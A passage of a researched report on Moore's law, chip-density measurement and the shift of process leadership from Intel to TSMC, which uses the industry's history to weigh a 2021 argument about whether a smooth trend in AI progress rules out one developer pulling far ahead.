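# Changes of leadership among chipmakers under the steady trend of Moore's law

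## What Moore's law describes, who makes chips, and why the case is argued over

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a roughly steady pace, about every two years since the 1970s. Physics does not require this trend, and sustaining it has taken decades of engineering and hundreds of billions of dollars. It is named after Gordon Moore, who, according to Intel's *Moore's Law*, described it in 1965 while directing research at the Californian firm Fairchild Semiconductor and founded Intel with Robert Noyce three years later.

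Moore's law describes the industry as a whole. The trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the leading firm has changed. Intel made the best transistors for decades, and then the Taiwanese company TSMC overtook it. Both now rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. In 2021, people discussing artificial intelligence brought up this history while debating whether a field can advance smoothly while one participant gets far ahead of the rest.

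### What Moore counted

A transistor is a tiny switch that turns an electric current on or off. Manufacturers build transistors in silicon because it is a semiconductor. According to ASML's *The building blocks of technology*, mixing in materials such as phosphorus or boron changes how well silicon conducts, which makes the switching possible. Engineers measure the parts in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. A red blood cell is about 7,000 nm across, while the smallest features on an advanced chip are a few dozen nm. Features this small allow Apple's A16 phone processor to hold 16 billion transistors.

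*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts with the economic reason for putting many components on one chip. A simple circuit needs much the same piece of silicon and the same package whether it carries ten components or twenty, so the cost of each component falls almost in proportion as more are added. But each added component can also fail, and a single fault can ruin the chip. Past a certain number of components, the losses from defective chips exceed the savings from adding more.

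A toy formula illustrates the trade-off, though Moore gave none himself. Suppose a chip costs C to make, holds n components, and works with probability e^(−n/k), where a larger k means a cleaner process. Each working component then costs C·e^(n/k)/n. This cost falls until n reaches k and rises afterwards, so its minimum is C·e/k, at n = k. If engineers improve the process and k rises, the most economical chip has more components and each one costs less. Moore's hand-drawn curves behaved the same way.

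In 1965 Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on a chip with 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. He projected about 1,000 components by 1970, each costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. His trend line was based on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

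Smaller components also work better, up to a point. Much of the power in a circuit goes into charging its wiring, and a smaller circuit has less wiring to charge. Moore expected a shrunken circuit to run faster on the same power per unit of area, so customers would get chips that were both cheaper and faster.

Ten years on, the doubling had roughly held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the causes of the growth to see whether it could last. Sixteen annual doublings from the first planar transistor in 1959 make a factor of about 65,000. Bigger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, for another 32. Together those make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, mostly ways of using less of the silicon for isolation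 and wiring and more for components.

Cleverness had therefore contributed more than either of the other factors, but it was nearly used up. Moore expected it to add only one more factor of four. Chips would keep growing and lines would keep getting finer, but with little left to gain from cleverness, he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s. This second forecast proved very accurate. Samuel K. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), reports that the number of transistors on a single chip had grown about 15-million-fold since 1971. That is just under 24 doublings in 49 years, or one about every 25 months.

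Moore's law has been less constant than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of it as "the only stable ruler" that companies can rely on, but points out that Gordon Moore revised the law within ten years of proposing it.

Moore counted components per chip, and part of the early growth came from making larger chips. Without that part, the 65,000-fold rise falls to roughly 3,200-fold, which is the growth in transistor density. Density is better for comparing manufacturers because the designer chooses the size of a chip, so size reveals little about the factory. Density is usually measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), though people disagree about how to count them.

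### From a design to a working chip

Engineers draw up a chip's layout with specialised software. The layout is transferred layer by layer onto reticles, the plates that hold the pattern for printing. The pattern is then printed onto a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across.

*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how a factory, or "fab", processes a wafer. Machines first deposit a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer, then coat it with resist, a substance that reacts to light. Next, in lithography, ultraviolet light shines through the reticle, and lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it onto the resist. The most common type of resist becomes soluble where the light lands. The factory washes those parts away and etches the material underneath with gases or chemical baths. It may then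 fire ions into the exposed silicon to adjust the silicon's conductivity, the step that turns a pattern into transistors. Finally, it removes the remaining resist before starting the next layer.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, aligned to within nanometres, and ASML's *How microchips are made* puts the time from design to mass production at up to four months. Most chipmakers' cleanrooms allow at most ten particles between 100 nm (about the size of a flu virus) and 200 nm per cubic metre of air, and none larger.

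Lithography is the step that most determines how small the transistors can be. It uses light with a wavelength of 365 nm for the coarsest work and 13.5 nm for the finest. The newest chips need the 13.5 nm light, which is called extreme ultraviolet (EUV).

At the end the manufacturer tests the chips, saws the wafer apart and packages the chips that work. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it can determine whether a process succeeds. Processing a wafer costs nearly the same whatever the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large chips, the firm has 48 to sell at a yield of 80% but only 12 at 20%, and each of those 12 has cost about four times as much.

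This is why chipmakers care so much about the difference between demonstrating a process and reaching volume production, which means making chips in commercial quantities at an acceptable yield. A laboratory can make a few excellent transistors years before any factory can sell them. Process leadership here means making the best transistors in volume at a given date, so a firm with an excellent process but a very poor yield does not have it.

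Chipmakers introduce new manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes. Through the 1970s and 1980s, Samuel Moore writes, the number in a node's name matched two physical dimensions that happened to be about equal: the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30%. Cutting the sides of a rectangle to 0.7 of their length reduces its area to 0.49 of the original, so about twice as many transistors fit in the same space.

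Node names kept shrinking by the same ratio (90 nm, 65 nm, 45 nm, 32 nm) after the physical dimensions had stopped shrinking in step. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Intel's 22 nm node, in 2011, had no 22 nm dimension; the gates were 26 nm long and half the wire spacing was 40 nm. Mark Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, complained that some companies had moved on to the next name with little or no gain in density. Bohr was a senior engineer at Intel and was criticizing its rivals, but his basic point was common knowledge in the trade. The label "7 nm" alone does not show which of two firms' processes is denser.

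### Who does what

Four kinds of company matter in this report. An integrated manufacturer designs chips and makes them in its own factories. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed. A "fabless" company, such as Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm, designs chips but has no factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry. An equipment maker sells the machines used in the factories.

Integrated firms were the norm in the early decades, but they came under strain because factories kept getting more expensive. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the think tank ICLE, puts the cost of a leading factory at a few million dollars in the late 1960s, low billions by the early 2000s, and $10–20 billion or more today. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of chipmaking capacity rises exponentially. The pattern is much less regular than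 Moore's law. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 article by Ross, which found that factories still cost about $2 billion, as they had in the late 1990s, although Rock's law implied $10 billion by then. Over fifty years, though, costs have clearly risen.

A foundry can bear such costs more easily because it pools orders from many customers and keeps its machines busy. Chip designers can then pay per wafer instead of building a multi-billion-dollar factory. Many firms chose this arrangement, and others gave up on the newest nodes altogether. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2012 presentation by Benini in which the number of manufacturers falls from 20 at the 130 nm node to 5 at the 22/20 nm node. GlobalFoundries, another foundry, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018. By 2020 only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still pursuing the most advanced processes for logic chips, which process data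 rather than store it.

ICLE describes competition among the three firms as a race that starts again with every node, in which a firm commits billions of dollars years before it knows whether the process will work or who will buy. ICLE is arguing against antitrust intervention, so it has reason to stress rivalry, but the spending figures support its account to a fair degree. TSMC has put roughly 30–50% of its revenue into factories and equipment in most years since 2009, which suggests that it does not feel safe.

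The companies that come up most often are these:

- Intel is the American integrated manufacturer that held process leadership for decades and had lost it by 2020.
- TSMC, which Morris Chang founded in 1987, is a foundry that makes only its customers' products: 12,682 of them for 534 customers in 2025, by the count in TSMC's *Company Profile*.
- Samsung, of South Korea, designs and makes its own chips and also works as a foundry, at one time for Apple and more recently for Tesla.
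- ASML makes no chips at all; it sells lithography machines and related services, with sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 according to ASML's *Strategic report*, and it is the sole producer of EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each by the account in Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025).

### Why people who study AI risk cite this industry

Some people who study the risks of advanced AI worry that one developer, or its AI system, could get so far ahead that nobody else could restrain it. A common reply is that AI improves fairly smoothly and many rich organisations are pushing in the same direction, so the runner-up should never be far behind. In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano over how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that some chipmakers have pulled ahead even though their industry follows a smooth trend and their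 rivals spend billions. If one firm can get far ahead under those conditions, then a smooth trend in AI does not show that AI developers will stay level. This counterexample gives no positive reason, however, to expect a runaway leader in AI.

The argument is easy to accept or reject too quickly, because it runs together four claims that need different evidence:

1. Leads occur. One firm gets ahead of its competitors while the industry's trend carries on undisturbed.
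2. The leads are large.
3. The trend hides them, so that somebody who saw only the industry's line would not know they were there.
4. A lead gives its holder decisive power.

A single clear case is enough to show that leads occur, but their size depends partly on the unit. A lead is the gap between the first firm and the second, measured in months or as a ratio of densities. If density doubles every two years, a firm 12 months ahead has about 1.4 times the density of its rival. If density doubles every year, as Moore first forecast, the same 12-month lead means twice the density.

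The familiar Moore's law chart plots a frontier line, which is the best density that any firm offers at each date. If the leader stalls and another company reaches the next point on time, the line stays straight and doesn't show the change of leader. It also doesn't show whether the second-placed firm is one month behind or thirty.

Decisive power is by far the most demanding of the four. In the AI debate, a decisive strategic advantage means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. A chipmaker could be years ahead of its rivals and enormously profitable without coming close to that.

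## How the density trend is built and why it looks smooth

A short formula defines the frontier line on the usual Moore's law chart. Write d_i(t) for the best transistor density that firm i offers at time t. The line is then

F(t) = max over all firms i of d_i(t).

Taking the maximum keeps the density and drops the name of the firm.

### Turning years into densities

Suppose density doubles every T years, and the follower is on the same curve as the leader but L years behind. The leader's density is then 2^(L/T) times the follower's. Conversely, a density ratio of R corresponds to a lead of L = T·log₂R years. With T = 2, a three-year lead corresponds to a ratio of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

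Customers would notice a factor of 2.8, but it is barely visible on a logarithmic chart. Transistors per chip have risen 15-million-fold since 1971, which is just over seven powers of ten, and a factor of 2.8 covers less than half of one power. The chart may not include a rival that is three years behind. If it did, and the chart were 20 cm tall, the rival would sit about 13 mm below the line.

Chipmakers advance in steps, one process node at a time. In the invented example below, firm A doubles its density every two years, then releases nothing new between year 6 and year 12. Firm B starts a year later and has no such gap.

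| Year | Firm A | Firm B | Frontier line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 1 | A alone |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | level |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | A ahead, 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | level |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | A ahead, 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | level |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 | A ahead, 2 to 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | level |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | level |
| 9 | 8 | 16 | 16 | B ahead, 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 16 | B ahead, 2 to 1 |
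| 11 | 8 | 32 | 32 | B ahead, 4 to 1 |

The frontier line rises in years 2, 4, 6, 9 and 11. The step in year 9 comes a year late, and the line then returns to its two-year pace. Over the same period, A loses a 2 to 1 lead and ends up trailing 4 to 1.

Density rises in steps, so the ratio between the two firms depends on when it is measured. Before the stall, A is ahead 2 to 1 for a year and then level with B for a year. The geometric mean is 1.4, which matches the formula's result for a one-year lead. If A finally ships a density of 16 in year 12, three years after B, and both firms then keep to a two-year rhythm, B's advantage alternates between 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, with a geometric mean of 2.8. A comparison therefore overstates a firm's lead just after its release and understates it just before.

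The frontier slips by the leader's delay or the runner-up's lag, whichever is shorter. A's next chip came four years late, but the frontier lost only one year because B was only a year behind. Had B been three years behind, the line would have stayed flat from year 6 to year 11, an obvious break in the trend. So if the line stays straight through a change of leader, the new leader was probably close behind when the old one stalled. But if the leader keeps to schedule, the line doesn't show how far ahead it is.

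Plotting each firm separately makes changes of leadership visible. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (2018) does this for four makers of advanced logic chips: GlobalFoundries, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. It showed Intel slightly ahead in 2017. Its projections had TSMC passing Intel in 2018 and both TSMC and Samsung ahead of Intel from 2019 through 2022.

### One company's record

If the frontier combines the best chips from several firms, a single firm's record should look rougher. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, examined the longest public series they could find. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the densest product from Fairchild or, later, Intel, following Gordon Moore's career.

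The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's two forecasts. But chip area also doubled every 8.3 years, so density rose more slowly. It doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that.

Straight lines at these rates fitted the densities badly, and every point from 1999 onwards lay above the line. Burg and Ausubel therefore tried a sum of S-curves,

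T(t) = Σ K_i / (1 + e^(−r_i(t − τ_i))),

where T(t) is now the density at time t. Each wave i starts slowly, has its midpoint at time τ_i and levels off at K_i, and r_i sets how steep it is. Six waves fitted best, with midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly moved for three years or more. A tenfold rise in six years is a doubling every 22 months. Spread the same rise over nine years, to include the pause, and it becomes a doubling every 33 months or so, which is the long-run average again.

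Burg and Ausubel link the waves to new techniques, such as the silicon gate in 1971 and deep-ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s. They also suggest that the pauses occur partly because a firm needs several years of sales from a working process to recover the cost of developing it.

Burg and Ausubel's six S-curves have eighteen adjustable parameters, and the series has at most one point per year, so their result needs some caution. The six waves still scored better than the straight lines on a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters (−46 against −26, where lower is better). But Burg and Ausubel located the waves by searching for bursts followed by flat years, and they favoured flat stretches, so they were likely to find pauses. They also had no comparable series for other firms, so they could not check whether a rival moved ahead while Intel paused. I would not rely on the exact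 number of waves, but the unevenness looks real, and some flat stretches lasted long enough for a competitor a year or two behind to draw level.

Density data from many firms are also uneven. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from five generations, sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. A trend of doubling every 26 months accounted for 76% of the variation, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

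### What keeps the line straight

Taking the maximum smooths over one firm's stall. It can't explain why somebody always reached the next step at roughly the expected time.

The trend looks smooth partly because the industry wrote down its expected timing. Gordon Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that chipmakers at first brought out a new generation about every three years, each twice as dense as the last, without analysing their pace. They then noticed the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, eventually made it a formal goal in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. According to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the 2001 edition gave the consensus of a worldwide group of experts on developments up to 2016.

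A shared timetable is useful because no chipmaker can produce a new generation of chips alone. The suppliers of lithography machines, resists and design software all have to start work years earlier and be ready at about the same time.

Firms also had a strong reason to keep up. Moore compares chipmaking to selling real estate, since finished silicon had sold for about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. He calls having half the density of competitors "competitively catastrophic", because such a firm needs twice the area to make the same circuit, which raises its costs, and its chips are usually slower.

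The timetable did not stop firms from moving faster, however. Moore writes that once firms recognised three years as the norm, they moved to two-year generations to get ahead of the competition, and miniaturisation sped up. The published pace was therefore a minimum, which explains why leading firms tried so hard not to fall behind it, but not why none got far ahead of it. Part of the reason may be that firms need to recover the cost of each process, and replacing one early means giving up years of sales from equipment they have already bought. Chipmakers also buy from many of the same suppliers, and none can print finer lines than the available machines allow.

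Many writers call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, including Mollick and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Tuomi argues instead that the law drove nothing, and that chips improved quickly because of unusual economic conditions in which the supply of technology, rather than users' needs, set the direction. The two accounts are easier to combine than Tuomi suggests. Those conditions could explain why firms could advance so fast, and the law, as a shared timetable, could explain why they advanced roughly in step. Mollick adds a third influence, foreign competition. By about 1980 the industry had settled on a few production methods and two main products, memory chips and microprocessors, which made it easier for foreign firms to enter. Their arrival helped to sustain the pace.

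Keeping to that pace became far more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as a product:

growth rate of density = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the growth rate is unchanged, research productivity has fallen to about an eighteenth of its old level, a decline of between 6 and 7% a year over about 45 years.

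The line therefore stayed straight even though the steps got harder, because the industry's effort grew fast enough to make up for it. The timetable explains why effort kept pace. If firms treat the date of the next generation as fixed, they have to adjust the budget to meet it.

The blog Nintil disputes the figure of 18, arguing that Intel dominates the total research spending and that many of the other firms counted never set the frontier. The objection is fair, because research at a firm that never has the best process does not raise F(t) directly. Counting different firms would change the multiple, but probably no reasonable choice would eliminate the increase, given how steeply the price of a leading factory rose in roughly the same period.

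### How to measure density

Comparing firms requires a single density figure for each firm's process, and node names do not provide one. Transistors at the "7 nm" node have gates 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*.

Burg and Ausubel calculated density by dividing the number of transistors on a finished chip by its area. Bohr points out that this figure depends heavily on the chip's design. Two chips from the same factory can differ greatly in density because one has more cache memory or was designed for higher speed.

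One could also multiply the distance between neighbouring gates by the distance between neighbouring wires. This gets closer to what the factory can do, but it ignores how engineers arrange transistors into standard cells, the ready-made blocks used to assemble a chip. Using the cell's height instead of the wire spacing helps, but still misses changes in the cell's width. On its 10 nm process, Intel went from two inactive "dummy" gates at the edge of a cell to one. SemiWiki reports a benefit of about 20% from this change, which the gate spacing doesn't reflect. When density doubles every two years, a 20% gain takes about six months, so a measure that omits one such detail could misstate a chipmaker's lead by that much.

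Bohr's proposal, which Intel published in 2017, uses two common cells. One is a NAND gate, which combines two signals and has four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing. The formula is

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area).

The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs. If a process fits the NAND gate into 0.04 square micrometres (µm²) and a 36-transistor flip-flop into 0.30 µm², the two densities are 100 and 120 MTr/mm², and the weighted result is 108 MTr/mm². Firms that take chips apart can measure the cells and check a manufacturer's claimed density.

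Merritt (2017), in *Foundries Need Clear Benchmarks*, called Intel's formula "somewhat self-serving" and reported that rival foundries had not responded to it. He suspected that Intel was ahead on density and that the others did not want to admit it. The formula may still be good, but Intel had an obvious reason to propose it in 2017, before the trouble with its own 10 nm process was fully apparent.

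The formula covers only logic. Bohr left out memory because its share varies so much from chip to chip, and he asked firms to report memory cell size separately. According to IEEE Spectrum, the engineer Philip Wong and his collaborators proposed three numbers, one each for logic, memory and the connections between the two.

Keeping memory separate matters more than it used to, because logic and memory no longer shrink at the same rate. The memory on a processor is mostly SRAM, a fast type used for caches. It consists of one small cell repeated millions of times, which engineers have already packed very tightly. Logic cells have more room for improvement. For example, engineers can make a logic cell shorter by removing one of the wiring tracks that run across it, which fits more cells into the same area without shrinking the transistors. Gwennap, in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, notes that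 TSMC relies increasingly on design changes to shrink its logic, and that these changes do not help SRAM.

### The trend in 2025 and 2026

Density no longer doubles every two years. A new generation would normally double logic density, but Gwennap reports that TSMC had cut the expected gain for its 3 nm generation to a factor of 1.6. That generation was due three years after the 5 nm one, and at that rate density doubles every 4.4 years.

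Memory density has improved much less than logic density. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), logic was still more or less following its historical trend, but SRAM scaling had "completely collapsed". In the enhanced version of TSMC's 3 nm process, an SRAM cell took up 0.021 µm², the same as at 5 nm. In the basic version, it was only 5% smaller than at 5 nm, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*.

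This limits the density gain of the whole chip. If a chip's area is half logic and half SRAM, making the logic 1.6 times denser without changing the SRAM shrinks the chip to 0.5/1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81 of its old area. Its overall density rises by a factor of only 1.23. Processors for machine learning use a lot of SRAM, so they gain less than most.

SRAM density improved in the next generation. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported from a conference that Intel's 18A process and TSMC's N2 process (its 2 nm generation) had both reached 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, an improvement of up to 23% for Intel and 12% for TSMC. Both used a 0.021 µm² cell. TSMC had already reached that cell size at 5 nm in 2020, so its improvement must have come from the supporting circuits around the cells. 3DTested's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives TSMC's N2 cell as 0.0175 µm², but the conference figure seems more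 reliable. Even a 0.0175 µm² cell would be just a sixth smaller than the one from five years earlier, whereas doubling density every two years would have made the memory almost six times denser.

For a whole chip, 3DTested lists N2 as 1.15 times as dense as the enhanced 3 nm process, which entered volume production about two years earlier. At that rate, density would take about ten years to double. TSMC scheduled the next process, A16, for the second half of 2026, and it adds another 7 to 10% to density. Chips are still improving in other ways. N2 uses 25–30% less power than the enhanced 3 nm process, and A16 saves another 15–20%.

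Because density now doubles more slowly, a firm in 2026 could be as many months ahead as Intel once was and have a much smaller density advantage. A three-year lead means 2.8 times the density if density doubles every two years, 1.6 times if it doubles every 4.4 years, and 1.2 times if it doubles every ten. Comparisons of power and speed therefore matter more now.

Engineers expect to increase density by shortening logic cells and, later, by stacking transistors. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* describes the Belgian research centre imec's plan to reduce cells from 6 wiring tracks at the 2 nm generation to 4.5 a few generations later. After that, imec expects a design called CFET, which places one transistor on top of another, to bring the cell down to 3 tracks. Halving a cell's height would double logic density even if nothing else shrank. The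 VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) includes an Intel paper on working CFET inverters, which are among the simplest logic circuits, with gates 45 nm apart, but this is still a long way from volume production.

### Could someone always find a smooth line afterwards?

A sceptic might say that Moore's law looks smooth only because people chose the measure in hindsight. Every technology has many measurable properties, and with enough to choose from, somebody will find one that rose steadily.

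The history of the law gives several reasons for scepticism. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chips with the lowest cost per component. By 1975, Tuomi points out, Moore had switched to the most complex chips in existence. In a 1979 article Moore called the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips from 1977 and 1978 that he plotted fall one to three orders of magnitude below the curve. In the early 1980s people took the law to be about memory chips, and later they applied it to processor speed.

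Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he could not find any that came close to what the technology allowed. Mollick writes that the line would look much less regular with those years filled in.

Tuomi concludes that Moore's law was never valid. I think this goes too far, because Moore announced both of his rates in advance. Mollick notes that people inside the industry knew about new products a year or two before everybody else, and the last point on Moore's 1965 chart was a Fairchild chip that had not yet gone on sale. But a year or two of inside knowledge cannot explain a rate that held for decades afterwards. Moore did mistime the slowdown. He expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep the yearly doubling going for a few more years, but radiation from the chips' own packaging corrupted the stored data, and the slowdown came immediately.

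The record also contradicts one popular version of the law, in which the number of transistors doubles every 18 months. That rate would have produced almost 33 doublings from 1971 to 2020, or growth of about 7 billion times. The actual growth was about 15 million times, so the 18-month version overstates it by a factor of more than 400.

Chipmakers also had reason to care about density whether or not its trend followed a straight line. Silicon sells by area, so the number of transistors per square millimetre largely determines what each transistor costs.

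A smooth chart of Moore's law is easy to produce. People changed what the law measured as the industry changed, and the best-known chart left out years that did not fit. Such a chart is weak evidence that each firm progressed smoothly, and even weaker evidence that the firms were close together.

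## Intel's lead and the failure of its 10-nanometre process

Between 2003 and 2014 Intel was well ahead of TSMC, at least in how it built the transistor itself. It introduced three major changes in those years, and TSMC took about four years or more to put each into volume production. Intel then chose an unusually large jump in transistor density for its 10 nm process, which reached laptops in quantity almost three years late.

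Intel did not hold first place continuously before 2003. James, an analyst who takes chips apart, writes in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* that TSMC had roughly caught up with the leading manufacturers by the 180 nm node. At 130 nm, TSMC was the first company to ship chips in volume with both copper wiring and a better insulator between the wires, which James thinks briefly put it ahead of Intel. Intel regained the lead at 90 nm.

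### Three changes to the transistor

Intel introduced strained silicon in its 90 nm process in 2003. Stretching or squeezing a silicon crystal in the right direction lets charge move through it more easily, so the transistor carries more current and switches faster. Intel's *Strained Transistors* describes a method for each of a chip's two kinds of transistor. NMOS transistors conduct with electrons, and Intel wrapped them in a film that puts the silicon under stress. PMOS transistors conduct with "holes", or missing electrons, and in these Intel replaced the silicon on either side of the channel with silicon-germanium, whose larger crystal lattice squeezes the channel. The strain moves the atoms by only about 1%.

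The size of this lead depends on what counts as the same technique. James notes that IBM, AMD and Fujitsu also used a stressed film at 90 nm, and AMD and IBM planned to ship processors with both kinds of transistor strained in the first half of 2005. Intel was perhaps two years ahead of AMD and IBM. But only Intel had the silicon-germanium version at 90 nm, and TSMC adopted it at 40 nm, around 2009, five or six years after Intel.

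The second change dealt with leakage. A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's gate from the channel that the gate controls. By 2004 this layer was only 1.0 to 1.2 nm thick, James writes, and charge was passing through it. Intel replaced it with a hafnium-based "high-k" material, which lets the gate act on the channel just as strongly through a thicker layer. It also made the gate from metal instead of polysilicon. Intel announced the first processors with these high-k metal gates, made at 45 nm, in November 2007 (*Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips*).

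The earliest high-k chip from a company other than Intel seems to have been a Panasonic part. Semiconductor Digest's *Panasonic Gate-First HKMG also First Out of the Gate* dates it to October 2010 from the code on its package. TSMC skipped high-k at 40 nm and adopted it at 28 nm, announcing volume production in October 2011 (TSMC, 2011). Samsung used high-k metal gates in its 32 nm process, which *Leading Edge Si Devices* (James, 2013) identified in a version of Apple's A5 chip.

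Intel's third change was to the shape of the transistor. In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel and controls it from one side. Intel's 22 nm process raised the channel into a thin upright fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it, so the gate could shut off the current more completely. Intel called this a tri-gate transistor, and most of the industry calls it a FinFET. Semiconductor Digest reported in 2011 that, compared with Intel's 32 nm transistors, the new ones could run 37% faster at a lower voltage or use half the power at the same speed. Intel put the extra cost at only 2–3%. It was due to start production in the last quarter of 2011 and sales in the first half of 2012.

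Samsung (2015) announced mass production of a FinFET phone processor in February 2015. TSMC followed in the third quarter, according to James (2023).

| Change | Intel | First rival | TSMC | Lead over TSMC | Lead Intel claimed in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon (with silicon-germanium) | 2003 | 2007, by Intel's account | about 2009 | 5–6 years | 3 years |
| High-k metal gate | November 2007 | Panasonic, October 2010 | October 2011 | 4 years | 3.5 years |
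| FinFET | late 2011 | Samsung, February 2015 | third quarter of 2015 | just under 4 years | up to 4 years |

The claims in the last column come from Mark Bohr, the Intel engineer who later proposed the density formula. PC Perspective (2011) reported his view that competitors were behind and falling further behind. His claims hold up fairly well. Intel led the first rival to follow it by about three years for high-k and a little over three for FinFETs, so Bohr somewhat overstated its lead over that rival. Measured against TSMC, his figures were about right or too low. His FinFET figure was also a forecast, made before Intel had sold any FinFETs.

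### Density gives a smaller lead

These are leads in the quality of the transistor. Intel's lead in density was smaller, and at times Intel was behind.

Intel's own figures show its lead in density at 14 nm. *10 nm technology leadership* (Mistry, 2017), presented to journalists and analysts at Intel's Technology and Manufacturing Day, gives the logic densities of its processes as 3.3 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) at 45 nm, 7.5 at 32 nm, 15.3 at 22 nm and 37.5 at 14 nm. EEJournal's *Intel's Semiconductor Secrets* (2017) reports that Mistry's colleague Ruth Brain said the 14 nm process was about 1.3 times as dense as competitors' 20, 16 and 14 nm processes, which were almost identical to one another in density. That puts the competitors at about 29 MTr/mm².

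According to James, TSMC started volume production at 20 nm in early 2014. Intel's best process in volume was still 22 nm, with a logic density of 15.3 million transistors per square millimetre. For some months in 2014, TSMC was therefore making chips with nearly twice Intel's logic density, although its transistors were still flat and Intel's had fins. Intel regained the lead that September with its 14 nm chips, which had 1.3 times the density of TSMC's. If density doubles every two years, that is a lead of about nine months.

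At the 2017 event, Intel's head of manufacturing, Stacy Smith, claimed "about a three-year lead in process technology", but Intel's own density formula and estimates put its competitors ahead. The claim rested on the argument that competitors' 10 nm processes, new in 2017, were only about as dense as Intel's 14 nm process from 2014. *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (Merritt, 2017) reports Intel's estimate that the 10 nm processes already in production at TSMC and Samsung had about half the 100.8 MTr/mm² planned for Intel's own 10 nm process. That is around 50 MTr/mm², a third more than the 37.5 MTr/mm² of the process Intel was using in production. SemiWiki's comparison still had Intel slightly ahead for 2017, so the order depends on the method and the exact dates, but neither comparison shows a lead close to three years.

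EEJournal was sceptical at the time, for a different reason. Intel was comparing processors that it designs alongside its manufacturing process to products that TSMC makes for outside customers. A fairer comparison would use the same type of chip. Intel had recently begun making FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them. Its 14 nm FPGAs were only just starting to ship, long after its rival Xilinx had shipped FPGAs made on TSMC's 16 nm process. EEJournal accepted that the 22 nm FinFETs had given Intel a large lead, but concluded that the gap was probably well under three years.

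Intel's claim looks better if one counts the 10 nm process it expected to start using later that year. Its density of 100.8 MTr/mm² was 2.1 times the 48.1 that Intel gave for TSMC's 10 nm process, a lead of just over two years. But TSMC's 7 nm process went into volume production in April 2018 at roughly 78 MTr/mm², which would have cut the ratio to 1.3. Even if Intel had kept to its schedule, its lead would have shrunk to about nine months within half a year or so.

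### The 14 nm process comes late

Intel had planned to introduce a new process every two years. In *Intel 32nm Technology*, Bohr (2009) presented a roadmap with 32 nm in 2009, 22 nm in 2011 and the next process in 2013. He told The Register (2012) that the next process, 14 nm, was still on track to be ready for production around the end of 2013.

In the same interview, Bohr described the main technical reason this would be hard. The 22 nm process had a minimum pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of 80 nm. He said this was the smallest pitch that could be printed in one go, so Intel would have to print some layers twice for 14 nm.

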